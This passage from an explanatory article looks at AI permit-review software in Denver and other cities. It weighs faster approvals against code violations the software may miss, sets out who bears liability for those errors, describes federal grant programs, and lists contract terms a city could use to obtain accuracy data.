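Denver opened the tool to the public later in 2026. ColoradoBiz's *Denver launches AI tool to speed permit application review* calls it StartSmart and describes it as a check for missing information and errors before submission.

CBS News' *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology* reports that a major residential project now takes an average of 160 days to get approval, "over three months faster" than in April. But in the spring, CBS News' *Denver resident's permitting problems helped forge city's relationship with new AI software* put the time at around seven months, or about 210 days, which would make the improvement about 50 days. Whichever figure is right, the tool had been open for only a few weeks, so it can't explain much of the change. CBS News doesn't report how many applications have been accepted in the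 first round or how many violations have been missed since the launch.

A test in Bellevue, Washington, gives a rough idea of whether 80% is realistic. The city ran 276 of its 2025 building permits through a rival product, Govstream.ai. In this simulation, the share of applications complete on first submission rose from 22% to 67% (City of Bellevue, 2026), though a complete application can still violate the code. Like Seattle's, the simulation used old permits, so nobody yet knows how live applicants will respond to the tool's advice.

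Denver's auditor planned to examine the city's use of AI in 2026. The audit would cover planning, governance and data controls across the city's technology department, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver approves $4.6 million AI-powered permit review contract*. The auditor could ask whether anyone is measuring CivCheck's errors, but the audit plan as described doesn't include measuring them.

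### Delay also does harm

Slow permits cost people money. In 2022, before she joined Clariti, Richman waited about seven months for anyone at the city to look at the plans for her house. She paid both rent and a mortgage in the meantime, and the project's cost rose by 20%. She now works for a company that sells a remedy for such delays, and the rise may have had other causes, but many applicants with no such interest have similar complaints.

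The wider effect of faster approvals may be larger. Sequeira reports on a 2026 paper in the Journal of Urban Economics about apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022. The researchers estimated that cutting approval times by 25% could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%, partly because projects would finish sooner and partly because more developers would start them. Software that speeds up only one stage of approval may cut the total time by much less than 25%.

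Delay can be dangerous too. People waiting for a new building with sprinklers and two good exits may be living in an old one without them, and a permit delayed for months may be for replacing faulty wiring. Nobody examines a plan while it sits in a queue, so seven months of waiting doesn't make the building safer. A city can safely shorten the queue as long as it doesn't shorten the examination.

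Including delay in the invented city's calculation greatly changes the result. If each day of waiting costs an applicant $100 and the software gets 1,000 permits issued 30 days sooner, applicants gain $3 million. At $80 an hour, the 167 staff hours are worth about $13,000, and each extra missed violation costs $1,600. The software could then miss almost two extra violations per application before its costs exceeded its benefits.

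That trade might be sensible for missing labels, which are cheap to fix and hurt nobody, but it would be absurd for fire exits. US agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a single extra death would outweigh the applicants' whole gain three times over. The case for speed is strong where a mistake costs little and someone can fix it later, but it doesn't justify spending less time checking fire exits.

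### Who pays when an error gets through

Delays show up in a city's budget much more reliably than missed violations do. Denver may have to refund up to $10,000 for a late permit, and in Florida an application can count as approved if a notice is late. A city usually pays nothing when it misses a violation.

In many American states, courts hold that a building department owes its duty to the public as a whole, so an owner can't sue it for a careless review. Statutes often add further immunity. Some states make exceptions, for example when an official knew about a dangerous violation and did nothing, but according to Thomas, departments are very rarely held liable. The rule is reasonable, because a city that had to insure every building it approved would probably review plans very slowly or stop reviewing them.

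An owner is more likely to sue the architect or engineer, who remains responsible for a negligent design even if the city approved it. But many states bar such claims a fixed number of years after construction, and many small houses have no licensed designer. Under the model building code, a permit doesn't make a violation legal, so the owner may have to pay to fix it no matter who caused it.

Vendors try to avoid responsibility for errors. Clariti's co-chief executive, Cyrus Symoom, told Sequeira that CivCheck is a fact-checker and that it is up to the planner to vet any mistake. Clariti's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency* calls the product a "screening and guidance solution" and leaves code interpretations to the city's professionals. Software contracts also commonly disclaim any promise that results are correct and cap damages, often at about what the customer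 has paid.

So the vendor relies on a planner whose employer is usually immune, and the designer's insurer, the owner or the people inside the building bear the loss, though none of them takes part in the purchase. A city that looked only at its own costs would omit the last part of the calculation and, in the invented example, report a saving of 167 hours.

### Federal money for faster permits

Two US federal programs could have made cities count missed violations, since both were new in 2026. HUD's *Automated Permitting Systems Demonstration NOFO*, a notice of funding, describes the smaller one, a competition for a total of $3 million, which is less than Denver's contract. HUD expected to make six awards of $300,000 to $1.5 million each, with work starting in October 2026.

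Grant winners must track permit timelines, revision cycles and review outcomes before and after they install the software, along with costs and staff workload. They must also document "accuracy of application", which could mean how well applicants fill in their forms or how well the software checks them. HUD's stated goals don't mention missed violations. But HUD has to approve each winner's project plan, which may include how the city collects its data, so it could still ask for a count of missed violations. The grant can pay staff to assemble outcome data, and a blind second review would seem to qualify. Clariti's *HUD Permitting Modernization Grant*, an advertisement to cities, promises "light reporting" and stresses that HUD named CivCheck in the notice. HUD also named three other products and said it was endorsing none of them.

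The larger program is the Innovation Fund in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which was enacted on July 11, 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Sequeira describes the fund as $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. Enterprise Community Partners, a housing nonprofit, describes it more broadly as competitive grants for infrastructure and housing construction. The law authorises the money for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, but Congress still has to appropriate it. HUD has until July 2027 to set up the program.

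Rhondeau (2026) explains in *Cities That Grow Housing Supply Get Paid* that local governments would get the money only after proving that their housing supply had grown. This rewards results instead of plans, but also gives cities another reason to approve buildings quickly. HUD could balance that by asking applicants that use AI review to report how many violations the AI misses.

### What a contract can secure

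Until someone else requires accuracy figures, a city has to get them through its contract. Denverite reports that under Denver's plan for CivCheck, the company may not use the city's data for training, people must oversee any final product, and data will be deleted under the city's retention policies. These conditions protect privacy and establish who makes the decision, but Denver wouldn't learn from them how often the software is wrong.

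Four further terms would help:

- **Test access.** The city may run old plans with known violations through the software whenever it likes, and publish the results. Without this term, a licence might forbid testing altogether, as one law school discovered just before signing.
- **Logs.** For every check, the vendor keeps the rule, the sheet, the measurement the AI read, the software version and the result, including "not checked". The city needs these for as long as it might have to trace a fault, so a deletion clause meant to protect privacy shouldn't cover them.
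- **Error reports.** The vendor tells every customer about a serious error within a few days of learning about it. If CivCheck overlooks standpipes in Honolulu, it may well do so in Denver.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives, say, 30 days' warning before it changes the AI model or a rule. The city can then rerun its test plans and keep the old version if the new one does worse.

A small city may struggle to get all four from a vendor with a standard contract, and could do better by buying jointly with its neighbours. Denver has more leverage than most because it plans to buy CivCheck's modules in stages. It could refuse to pay for the next module until it has seen how many violations the previous one missed.
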